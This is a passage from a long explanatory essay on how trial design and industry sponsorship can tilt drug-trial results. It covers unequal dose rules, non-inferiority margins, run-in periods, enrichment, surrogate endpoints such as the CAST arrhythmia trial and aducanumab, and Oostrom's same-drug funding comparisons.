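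Olivier, Alyson Haslam and Vinay Prasad examined 62 head-to-head trials that led to FDA approval of drugs for advanced cancer between 2009 and 2021. In 40 of them, the rules for reducing doses or giving G-CSF differed between the arms. The difference favoured the new drug in 34 trials and the comparator in six. MDedge's *Are head-to-head cancer drug trials rigged?* reports that, of the 34, half had unequal rules only for doses, 41 percent only for G-CSF and the rest for both.

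Some of these differences presumably have good medical reasons, since drugs with different side effects may need different rules. But if the reasons were purely medical, we would expect the comparator to benefit more often. If each difference were equally likely to favour either arm, a split as lopsided as 34 to six in favour of the new drug would occur less than one time in 10,000. Olivier told MDedge that industry sponsorship was probably the main cause, but that he wasn't criticising companies for pursuing profit.

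The study did not measure how much the unequal rules changed the trials' results, and the effect could be anything from none to large. It also covered only trials that led to approval. If favourable rules help a drug succeed, they will be more common among approved drugs than among all drugs tested.

Investigators may also stop treatment with the comparator sooner than they would with a new drug, especially when they know which drug each patient is taking. Olivier gives the example of sorafenib, a liver cancer drug. Patients took it for 5.3 months when it was the new drug, but for 3.7 months when it was the comparator in a later trial and 2.8 months in another. Across the cancer drugs that he and his colleagues examined, median treatment time fell from 6.0 months to 4.9 when a drug became the comparator. However, the time was shorter in only 48 percent of the comparisons, so this evidence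 is weaker than it looks.

### When a worse drug counts as "non-inferior"

In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor also chooses how much worse its drug may be. Suppose an old drug cures 80 percent of patients and a new one cures 75 percent, in a trial with 1,000 patients per arm and a margin of 10 percentage points. The difference is −5 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one such trial to the next, is

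√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0186, or 1.86 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of −5, from about −8.7 to −1.3 points. The whole interval lies below zero, so the new drug is significantly worse than the old one, but it also lies above −10, so the new drug is non-inferior. Both can be true because a non-inferior drug only has to stay within the margin. "Non-inferior" therefore does not mean "as good", and in this example an estimated 50 fewer patients in every 1,000 would do well on the new drug than on the old one.

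A wide margin can be reasonable. Patients might accept a slightly lower chance of cure from a drug that is much safer, or that they can take by mouth at home instead of by infusion in hospital. But how much they should give up is a value judgement, and the sponsor is the first to make it.

The larger danger is that this can happen repeatedly. Suppose the 75 percent drug becomes the standard treatment and the next company uses it as the comparator, with the same margin and number of patients. A new drug that cures 70 percent will probably pass too. The table continues the series, with each new drug 5 points worse than the one before.

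| Trial | Comparator cures | New drug cures | 95% interval if the trial matches these rates (points) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | −8.7 to −1.3 | 76% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | −8.9 to −1.1 | 71% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | −9.1 to −0.9 | 67% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% | −9.2 to −0.8 | 64% |

All four drugs pass in about 23 percent of such series, and the last drug's cure rate is then 20 percentage points lower than the rate at the start. If 60 percent of patients would recover on placebo, the last drug has no effect.

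ICH's rule that the margin can't exceed the comparator's reliable effect should prevent that last step. The comparator in the fourth trial is only 5 points better than placebo, so a 10-point margin would be too wide. But applying the rule requires knowing the comparator's effect, and in this series nobody has tested the second, third or fourth company's comparator against placebo. Comparing every new drug with the original one would be safer. The 70 percent drug would then be 10 points worse than its comparator, with an interval from about −13.8 to −6.2, and would fail.

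The series depends on each new drug being worse than the last. If new drugs are on average as good as old ones, standards need not fall, though a wide margin still makes it easier for the worse ones to pass.

A strict margin helps only if people accept the result. In another Pfizer trial that Jørgensen and colleagues examined, voriconazole failed to show non-inferiority to a form of amphotericin B in cancer patients with neutropenia and unexplained fever. FDA staff pointed out in a letter to the journal that voriconazole was significantly worse by the analysis planned in advance. The trial's abstract nevertheless called it "a suitable alternative". Of 15 later articles that cited the trial's main conclusions, five accepted that judgement and seven noted that the trial had not shown non-inferiority.

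### Could the trial have detected a difference?

Even with a sensible margin, two drugs can have similar results because the trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between them.

If 50 percent of depressed patients in a trial improve on an established drug and 50 percent improve on a new one, those results alone can't show whether either drug worked. Both may have worked, or neither may have had any effect in this trial, perhaps because the patients had mild depression that would have lifted anyway or because many of them stopped taking their tablets.

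A third arm on placebo can settle the question. If only 35 percent of patients improve on placebo, and the trial is large enough to rule out chance, the established drug has shown its effect and the trial had assay sensitivity. The new drug's similar result is then evidence in its favour. If 49 percent improve on placebo, the trial couldn't detect even a drug known to work, so the new drug's result is no evidence in its favour. The placebo arm also lets researchers test directly whether the new drug works.

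Without a placebo arm, the sponsor has to use earlier trials to argue that the established drug works. Under ICH's guideline on control groups, the sponsor should show that this drug has regularly beaten placebo in similar trials, and that the new trial resembles them in its patients, doses and endpoints and was carried out well. The fluconazole trials show why the resemblance matters. Amphotericin B had a good record against placebo, but mostly in its intravenous form, so that record is little evidence of how it would perform in a trial that used the oral form.

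Trials that find the new drug superior don't have this weakness, since finding a difference shows that the trial could detect one, but the comparator's dose can still make them unfair. Haloperidol at 20 mg a day may well beat placebo on symptoms, so a placebo arm would show that the trial had assay sensitivity even though the dose exaggerated haloperidol's side effects.

### What sponsors can say in their defence

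Companies often run one trial in many countries to satisfy many regulators. The best treatment in the United States may be unavailable elsewhere, so a comparator available in every trial country may look outdated to an American reviewer. Of the 16 approvals that Hilal and colleagues faulted, 15 rested on international trials, according to DocWire News. That fits the explanation, but we can't establish it without knowing how many of the other 80 approvals also rested on international trials.

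Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Chinese data, with suboptimal comparators in 20 percent of trials that recruited only in China and 8 percent of international ones. Part of the gap may come from their method, because they accepted a comparator in an international trial if American regulators had approved it or American guidelines recommended it. Still, international recruitment can't be the main explanation for suboptimal comparators in their sample, because 41 of the 60 trials that had them recruited only in China.

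The standard of care can also change during a cancer trial, which can take years. It would be unfair to blame a sponsor for that, and Zhang and colleagues didn't. They used only guidelines published before each trial's ethical approval, and they excused 24 further trials on the basis of later guidelines, American guidelines or American approvals. The remaining 60 trials had comparators that were already second-best when the trials received ethical approval. Experts can also disagree about which treatment is best at a given time, as the FDA and Moderna did in 2026 over the right comparator for an influenza vaccine.

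Critics attack placebo more often than any other comparator, but sponsors have a strong scientific argument for using it. A placebo trial shows directly whether a drug works, whereas a trial against an established drug may lack assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. The ethical question is what patients lose by going without treatment. In the version that Olivier quotes, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, said researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one. It allowed placebo where no proven treatment exists, or where there are compelling scientific reasons for it and patients face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. That standard permits a few weeks of placebo for hay fever but not placebo for a deadly fungal infection. Sponsors can often avoid the dilemma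 by giving every participant the standard treatment and adding either the new drug or a placebo.

These arguments justify some choices of comparator, but they have little bearing on how a trial uses the comparator. A sponsor with good reasons to compare its drug with haloperidol or chemotherapy can still give that treatment at the dose that works best, and apply the same rules to both arms when patients fall ill in the same way.

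## How can the choice of patients and endpoints decide the result?

A sponsor can influence a trial's result by choosing who takes part and which outcome counts as success, even if it gives the comparison drug at its best dose and applies the same rules to both groups. Regulators accept most of these choices and recommend some of them. Problems tend to appear later, when a doctor treats people unlike those in the trial or assumes that a better test result means a longer life.

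### The patients a trial leaves out

The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) lists accepted ways to make a drug's effect easier to detect. Sponsors may exclude people who are unlikely to tolerate the drug, who take medicines that could interact with it, or whose other illnesses would probably stop them from finishing the trial. These exclusions reduce variation unrelated to the drug, and some protect people from harm. But they can leave out elderly patients and those with several illnesses, who may be the drug's main users. The FDA says it isn't clear that unrelated illnesses and medicines interfere with measuring a drug's effect, which weakens the case for excluding people because of them.

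Eligibility rules can exclude a large share of patients. *Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* describes an analysis of more than 125,000 people with common cancers in Alberta, Canada. Under exclusion criteria that most cancer trials use, 38 percent were ineligible, most often because they were over 75.

*A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* covers 52 studies that compared trial participants with patients in everyday practice. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that the participants were unrepresentative or that the differences might limit how far the results apply. Heart patients in everyday practice, for example, were generally older, more often female, and more likely to have other diseases than those in major trials. This count of researchers' conclusions doesn't show how much the drugs' effects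 differed.

Exclusion rules explain only part of the gap. Averitt, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Translating evidence into practice*, selected hospital patients who met the eligibility criteria of published trials, and these patients still differed fundamentally from the trials' participants. In *Representation and Outcomes of Individuals With Schizophrenia Seen in Everyday Practice*, about 4 percent of participants in trials of long-term antipsychotic treatment went back into hospital within roughly nine months, compared with 14 percent of everyday patients who would have qualified for such trials. One likely reason is that people who volunteer for a trial differ from those who don't, so a sponsor that dropped all its exclusion rules would still have an unusual group of patients.

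How much the choice of patients matters depends on whether a reader looks at the relative or the absolute effect. The FDA gives the example of a drug that halves the death rate. It might reduce deaths from 10 percent to 5 among high-risk patients, and from 1 percent to 0.5 among low-risk patients. The relative effect is the same, but doctors would have to treat 200 low-risk patients to prevent one death, compared with 20 high-risk patients. A sponsor that enrols high-risk patients therefore needs a smaller trial and gets a larger absolute benefit. This is a legitimate way to save time and money, as long as nobody promises lower-risk patients the same absolute benefit.

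### Run-in periods

In a run-in, all the patients take the same treatment before randomisation, and the investigators then randomise only those who did well enough. A placebo run-in can identify people who forget their tablets or who get better anyway. A run-in on the new drug can also remove people who tolerate it badly.

Suppose 1,000 patients start a new drug and 200 of them become dizzy within a year. On placebo, 40 of the 1,000 would have become dizzy, so the drug is responsible for 160 cases. Now suppose the company begins its trial with a run-in on the drug, and 150 of the 200 become dizzy and leave during it. Of the 850 who remain, 50 (5.9 percent) would become dizzy if they stayed on the drug, while the placebo rate would still be 4 percent.

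If the company randomises 425 people to each arm, it should see about 25 cases of dizziness on the drug and 17 on placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The company could truthfully report that the rates did not differ significantly. A doctor who prescribed the drug to 1,000 new patients would still see 200 cases. The randomised comparison is fair, but it applies only to people who have already tolerated the drug. Readers can correct for this if the company reports how many people left during the run-in and why.

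Novartis's PARADIGM-HF trial compared the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan with an older drug, enalapril. *“Real World” Eligibility for Sacubitril/Valsartan in Unselected Heart Failure Patients* describes the trial's run-in periods, in which patients worked up to the full dose of enalapril and then to the full dose of the new drug. To be randomised, they needed satisfactory kidney function and potassium levels, a systolic blood pressure of at least 95, and no symptoms of low blood pressure.

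About 20 percent of participants left during the run-ins, roughly half on each drug, according to *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure*. Patients with more severe heart failure, lower blood pressure or weaker kidneys were more likely to leave. Among those who stayed, 14.0 percent had symptoms of low blood pressure on the new drug, compared with 9.2 percent on enalapril. The new drug's disadvantage was therefore still visible after the run-ins, but both rates would probably be higher among patients who had not passed them. The benefit may depend less on this selection, because patients whose blood pressure dropped too far during the run-in, but who could still be randomised, benefited about as much as the others.

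Comparisons across many trials have found smaller effects than my invented example might suggest.

 

In *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia*, Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues (2019) examined 35 placebo-controlled trials, 29 of which had a run-in. The odds of sleepiness were 2.8 times as high on the drug as on placebo in trials with run-ins, and 3.5 times as high in trials without them. The drugs also looked slightly more effective in trials with run-ins. The data are too weak to support Hulshof and colleagues' statement that run-ins lowered the measured risks. Few trials lacked a run-in, so the confidence interval around the 3.5 runs from 1.2 to 10.7. Only two trials gave patients the tested drug during the run-in, so most of the run-ins could not have removed people for reacting badly to it.

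In *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022) matched trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes, using 66 trials with a run-in and 111 without. The drugs reduced the risk of these events by 17 percent in trials with a run-in and 12 percent in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was also no clear difference in how often patients stopped the drug because of side effects. Industry had supported more than 90 percent of the trials in both groups, so a run-in is not a sign of company sponsorship in this field.

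Two aspirin trials show how easy it is to overestimate the effect of a run-in. According to *Randomized controlled trials*, a paper on who fails run-ins, an American trial with a run-in reported 90 percent adherence and 44 percent fewer heart attacks, while a British trial without one reported 70 percent adherence and only 3 percent fewer. But if aspirin's benefit is proportional to the share of tablets people take, a 44 percent reduction at 90 percent adherence implies a reduction of about 34 percent at 70 percent adherence, so most of the gap must have other causes. The paper also cites a better test, a trial of the cholesterol drug lovastatin that kept the people who would have failed a run-in. Keeping them made the drug's measured effect 5.2 percent smaller.

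The scientific case for run-ins is strong when many people are likely to stop treatment. In ASCEND, an academic trial that reached patients by post, more than 40 percent of those who started a placebo run-in were never randomised. Including them would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power", according to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*. If 40 percent of participants stop taking a drug, its average effect falls to about 60 percent of its full size, and the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

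### Choosing patients who will respond

The FDA calls it enrichment when a sponsor chooses patients in whom a trial is more likely to detect a drug's effect, if it has one. Predictive enrichment means enrolling the patients most likely to respond. For example, a company might test a cancer drug only in people whose tumours carry the protein it attacks. This spares other patients a treatment that probably wouldn't help them, and doctors can use the same test for the protein to decide whom to treat. The FDA asks sponsors to consider whether doctors could use the test this way, and whether the drug might also help people outside the selected group.

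Trials of painkillers often select patients by trying the drug on them. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the usual design, called enriched enrolment with randomised withdrawal. Everyone first takes the drug for several weeks. Those who tolerate it and get enough relief, for example a 30 percent drop in pain, are then randomly assigned to continue the drug or switch to placebo, without knowing which they are taking.

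Suppose 1,000 people start such a trial and 550 qualify for the second stage. By the end, 60 percent of those who stayed on the drug still have good relief, compared with 40 percent of those who switched to placebo. The reported advantage is 20 percentage points. But 20 percent of 550 is 110, so only 11 percent of the people who started the drug would have lasting relief because of it. Both figures are correct, but a doctor deciding whether to start treatment needs the 11 percent figure.

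*Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life in patients* also raises the concerns that this design undermines blinding and tends to undercount side effects. All the participants have felt the drug's side effects, so those who switch to placebo may notice that the effects have gone. Some researchers defend the design, arguing that it resembles ordinary practice, where a doctor tries a drug and continues it only if it helps.

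A trial can also end too early to answer the question doctors care about. People may take opioids for chronic pain for years, but of 62 opioid trials discussed in *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, about half lasted a month or less and none lasted longer than 24 weeks. Trials this short can't show whether the relief lasts or what harm years of use might do. The paper also argues that finding a suitable opioid and dose for a patient can take many months. If so, a short trial may underestimate the drug's benefit.

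### What makes a surrogate valid

Sponsors use surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, partly because long trials are expensive. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* reports that between 17 and 78 percent of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome. A correlation between the two measures isn't enough. Among people with a bacterial infection, those with the highest fevers may be the most seriously ill, but a tablet that lowers the fever doesn't kill the bacteria.

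*Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* separates these two relationships. At the level of patients, the question is whether people with better surrogate values have better outcomes, which a single trial can show. At the level of trials, it is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, and answering that takes many trials. Researchers can treat each trial as a point on a graph and fit a line:

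effect on the outcome = a + b × effect on the surrogate.

For a good surrogate, the intercept a is close to zero, so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged has little effect on the outcome. The points also lie close to the line, so a treatment's effect on the surrogate accurately predicts its effect on the outcome. If the line explains only a quarter of the variation in the outcome effects, knowing a new drug's effect on the surrogate won't help much in predicting its effect on the outcome. Even a close fit may not hold for a drug that works differently from those already on the graph.

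*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes an earlier test, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the real outcome, then add the surrogate to the statistical model. If the treatment no longer makes a difference, the surrogate seems to capture the whole effect. Critics pointed out that this doesn't establish cause. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is linked to better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

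### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Heart attacks often damage the heart's electrical system, causing extra beats in the lower chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is fatal without rapid treatment. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent sudden deaths too.

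The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested that expectation from 1987. It compared three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with placebo. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. This form of enrichment meant that every patient in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate.

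In 1989 an interim analysis found more deaths on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Their 1991 report gave these results for 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

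Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die, which amounts to about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in less than a year. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the investigators continued to test moricizine in a second trial, CAST II, which ended in 1992 after more deaths and cardiac arrests on the drug.

The drugs suppressed extra beats, but they could also cause fatal rhythms, especially in hearts with scars and a poor blood supply. Counting extra beats measured only the effect that doctors hoped would save lives. If a company had used that count as its endpoint, the drugs would almost certainly have passed. As a test of whether the drugs prevented deaths, such a trial would have had a false-pass rate close to 100 percent.

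A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how researchers can overlook deaths when looking at a surrogate endpoint. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Among patients with heart recordings at the end, severe arrhythmias occurred in two of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo. That comparison left out the patients who had died, nearly all of whom had been on the drug. The researchers called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

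The philosopher Bennett Holman sees the history of these drugs as a case of massive sponsorship bias. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* examines his argument. Companies certainly gained from the belief that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. But the belief also made medical sense, and a public body thought it plausible enough to test in a large trial. The surrogate endpoint could mislead doctors without any company deceiving them.

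*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines went too far when they extended the warning from CAST to people with other forms of heart disease. Most of CAST's patients had had a recent heart attack, and few had received procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. The trial is strong evidence against using the drugs in similar patients, but weaker evidence about anyone else.

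### Do surrogates make drugs look better?

CAST is an extreme case, so it doesn't show how surrogates usually perform. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (2013), Ciani, Buyse and colleagues compared 84 trials that used surrogates with 101 that used outcomes such as survival or quality of life. Each trial had appeared in one of six leading medical journals in 2005 or 2006.

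The treatments cut the odds of a bad result by 49 percent in the surrogate trials and 24 percent in the others. Ciani and colleagues report a ratio of odds ratios of 1.47 (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.01). Of the surrogate trials, 62 percent favoured the treatment, compared with 37 percent of the others. Risk of bias did not differ between the two groups, so, as with sponsorship, the standard ratings would not have revealed the gap.

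The size of the difference is less certain than the main estimate suggests. When the researchers also adjusted for whether a trial took place at a single centre, the ratio fell to 1.28 and was no longer statistically significant (0.96 to 1.72). The two groups of trials also tested different treatments. Even in a sound trial, a drug can have a larger effect on a surrogate, because the surrogate is often closer to what the drug does in the body. A blood pressure pill should affect blood pressure more reliably than it affects strokes, so it is a mistake to expect an equally large effect on strokes.

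Comparing the same drugs on surrogate endpoints and on patient outcomes would be more informative, but little such evidence exists. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* found larger effects in pivotal trials that used surrogates than in later trials that measured patient outcomes, but only three later trials were available.

Ciani and colleagues' data also don't show that companies rely on surrogate endpoints more than other sponsors do. Non-profit sponsors paid for 58 percent of the trials that used surrogates and 56 percent of the others. Surrogates may help make some drugs look better than they are, but in this sample they don't explain why company-sponsored trials report more favorable results than independent ones.

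### Shrinking tumours and longer lives

Cancer trials use two main surrogates, usually in place of overall survival, which is the time until death from any cause. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

*Association between progression-free survival and overall survival in women receiving first-line treatment* cites studies of breast cancer that had spread, in which the correlation between progression-free survival and overall survival ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. These correlations are across individual patients, so even 0.81 doesn't show that a drug that delays tumour growth will extend life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on cancer surrogate endpoints more broadly and describes their association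 with survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

The lung cancer drug gefitinib shows how the choices of surrogate and patients can interact. Ciani and colleagues recount that the FDA approved it in 2003 because it shrank some patients' tumours. Two later studies found no significant survival benefit, and in 2005 the FDA barred its use in new patients. In 2015 the agency approved it again, this time for people whose tumours carry certain mutations in the protein it blocks. The early responses came mostly from a minority of patients, and trials in a mixed group diluted the benefit.

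### How many accelerated approvals held up?

Since 1992 the FDA has granted some drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", on condition that the company runs a confirmatory trial. Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs, so they are a rough test of how well cancer surrogates work.

*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports a study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff of 46 cancer drug uses approved from 2013 to 2017 (one drug can have several uses). All had had at least five years for confirmatory trials. Only 20 (43 percent) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, while 19 had failed to show one and seven still had trials under way.

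The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 uses (63 percent) to regular approval, so at least nine became regular approvals without a demonstrated benefit to survival or quality of life. Many conversions relied on another surrogate. Of all 48 conversions in the wider sample, 44 percent were based on progression-free survival and 40 percent on overall survival. Most of the rest relied on tumour response, and the FDA converted one approval even though the confirmatory trial had been negative.

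Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, counted 166 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still awaiting a decision. Of the 102 converted, 34 had improved overall survival in the confirmatory trial. Only 35 of the trials reported quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

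Naci and colleagues examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and estimated what patients gained from having the drugs early. About 179,000 people in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received the drugs during the early-access period. Only 45 percent of them took a drug for a use with an overall survival benefit. The estimated gain was about 76,000 years of life, and three approvals accounted for 68 percent of it. Seventeen percent of the patients received drugs for uses that companies later withdrew.

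These figures show that a surrogate result good enough for accelerated approval has often not led to a demonstrated benefit, even after many years. They don't measure the share of drugs that are ineffective, because a drug may delay symptoms without extending life, and a trial may be too small or too short to detect longer survival. Patients in the comparison arm may also receive the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival.

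### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, whose clinical endpoint was an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In March 2019 the company stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

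Biogen then analysed a larger set of data and reported a benefit in EMERGE. Patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points. The high dose had no benefit in ENGAGE. In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against treating EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it considered removing amyloid reasonably likely to help patients.

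Supporters could point to a plausible mechanism, a fatal disease with few treatments, and the fact that many patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for only part of the trial. Critics replied that the two trials had already tested amyloid as a surrogate, since aducanumab removed it in both but slowed the disease in at most one. The FDA had also turned to amyloid only after the clinical results were inconclusive. The drug had a serious side effect as well, with scans showing brain swelling in about a third of patients on the high dose.

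Later evidence partly supports the surrogate. In a 2022 trial, lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 percent, or 0.45 points on the same scale. This makes it more plausible that removing amyloid helps a little, though experts still disagree about whether patients would notice such a small difference. It doesn't establish that aducanumab works, and that question will probably remain open because Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial. On the evidence available in 2021, the critics had the better case, because the best reason to doubt the surrogate came from the drug's own trials.

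### When surrogates are worth using

The main argument for surrogates is that many trials would be impractical without them. The blood pressure trial in the first section needed about 121 people per arm to detect a fall in blood pressure. To detect a fall in strokes with the same significance level and power, the company would need about 14,400 people per arm, assuming that 2 percent of patients on placebo would have a stroke during the trial and that the pill prevents a quarter of those strokes. For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients in the world for such a trial. *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement* adds that waiting for long-term outcomes may put people with life-threatening conditions at risk.

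Overall survival can also be a poor endpoint for some cancers. *Overcoming the challenges of drug development in platinum-resistant ovarian cancer* recommends progression-free survival when patients live long after their cancer grows and often switch to the other arm's treatment, because later treatments can hide the first one's effect on overall survival.

Some surrogates have also predicted correctly. One is viral load, which measures how much HIV is in a patient's blood. In 1997 the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a publicly funded research network, reported a trial in 1,156 patients that compared two older drugs with the same two plus a newer one, indinavir. The three-drug combination reduced viral load much further, and it cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11 percent to 6 percent. Regulators could then use viral load to judge later HIV drugs with more confidence,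 because they had seen a treatment that lowered it also reduce AIDS and death.

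## Is the cause trial design, better drugs or unpublished results?

Cochrane found that sponsored studies report favourable results about 1.27 times as often as others. Companies could gain that advantage by choosing better drugs to test, by not publishing failures, or by designing trials that favour their drugs. They may well do all three, but each calls for a different response. If companies test better drugs, their results are accurate and need no correction. If they hold back failures, publishing them would fix the problem. If they choose favourable designs, even a complete set of results will mislead.

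The explanations also make different predictions. Suppose a company's drug does much better than a rival's in the company's own trials, but the two drugs do equally well in independent trials. The company's skill at picking good drugs can't explain that difference, because both sets of trials test the same drugs. If the company is holding back failures, the difference should shrink when researchers add the unpublished trials. If it is designing favourable trials, the difference should remain after that, but shrink when researchers compare only trials with similar doses, patients and lengths.

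### The same two drugs with different funders

The economist Tamar Oostrom made this comparison for drugs for depression and schizophrenia in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Different funders have often paid to compare the same two psychiatric drugs. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant venlafaxine (Effexor) in 1993 and spent about the next 15 years testing it against Eli Lilly's fluoxetine (Prozac). Venlafaxine did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All these trials were randomised and double-blind and examined the same standard outcomes.

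Three trials are weak evidence, because a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight even if funding made no difference. Oostrom therefore combined many such comparisons. Her 509 published trials, with 1,215 arms in total, came from two large reviews that covered journals, registries and regulators' files. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of its authors. In a Wyeth trial of venlafaxine against fluoxetine, only the venlafaxine arm counts as sponsored.

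Paroxetine and placebo show how the method works. In trials with a sponsored paroxetine arm, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression scores fell by at least half, compared with 31 percent on placebo. The drug's advantage was 16 percentage points. Without a sponsor, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, an advantage of only 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for this pair is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. (Only one trial of this pair lacked a sponsor, so the estimate means little by itself.)

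To average over all the pairs, Oostrom fitted a regression that amounts to

reported advantage = baseline for this drug in this pair + β × sponsored + controls.

The baseline accounts for how well a drug performs against a particular comparator, so β reflects only differences between trials of the same pair. The model controls for the decade of publication and the rating scale.

She estimates β at 0.17 standard deviations, and her standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. These standard deviations measure how much results vary between arms, not between patients. The average arm did 0.35 standard deviations better than placebo, or than the weakest arm if the pair had no placebo, so the sponsorship effect equals 49 percent of that advantage. A drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial when it was sponsored than when it was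 tested against the same opponent without a sponsor.

The effect holds in most of Oostrom's checks, but its size varies. It falls to 0.14 or 0.15 when she leaves out trials from before a drug's approval, and to 0.10 when she gives larger trials more weight. It rises to 0.25 when she compares only trials that different companies funded. That fits a financial motive, because a rival company gains from making the drug look worse and a university does not. For antipsychotics alone the estimate is 0.09, which is not statistically significant. This is surprisingly weak, given that Heres and colleagues found that 27 of 30 abstracts of antipsychotic trials favoured the sponsor. The difference may partly be because they rated how abstracts described the results, while Oostrom used the scores themselves.

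### Do companies test better drugs?

Oostrom compares each drug with itself, so the quality of the drug can't explain her 0.17, though it may explain part of Cochrane's 1.27. When she drops the baselines and compares all sponsored arms with all others, the sponsored arms do better. She concludes that industry tends to test more effective drugs than governments and academics do. She also gives a second reason for the pattern, that placebo arms never have a sponsor and usually do worse.

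The cause is easier to see in how companies move drugs through development. They usually test a drug in medium-sized phase II trials before paying for the larger phase III trials that regulators rely on. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined the p-values of results that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry of trials. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5 percent.

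Significant results were more common in phase III than in phase II. This could mean that sponsors manipulate the trials with the most money at stake, or that they abandon drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues linked trials across the phases and found that drugs with good phase II results were more likely to continue to phase III. For large companies, this selection explained almost all of the difference between the phases. For small companies, some of the difference remained unexplained, and the number of phase III results also jumped at the 5 percent significance threshold. We would expect such a jump if some small sponsors had reworked or withheld results that narrowly missed significance. Across all the trials, though, Adda and colleagues detected no bunching of results at the threshold.

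Abandoning a drug after a poor phase II trial is good practice, and it makes a company's later trials more successful without any bias. So it is credible that companies, at least large ones, back better drugs. But Adda and colleagues explain a gap between phases, not the gap between sponsored and independent trials, so their result doesn't show how much of Cochrane's ratio comes from better drugs.

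### What the FDA saw and what journals printed

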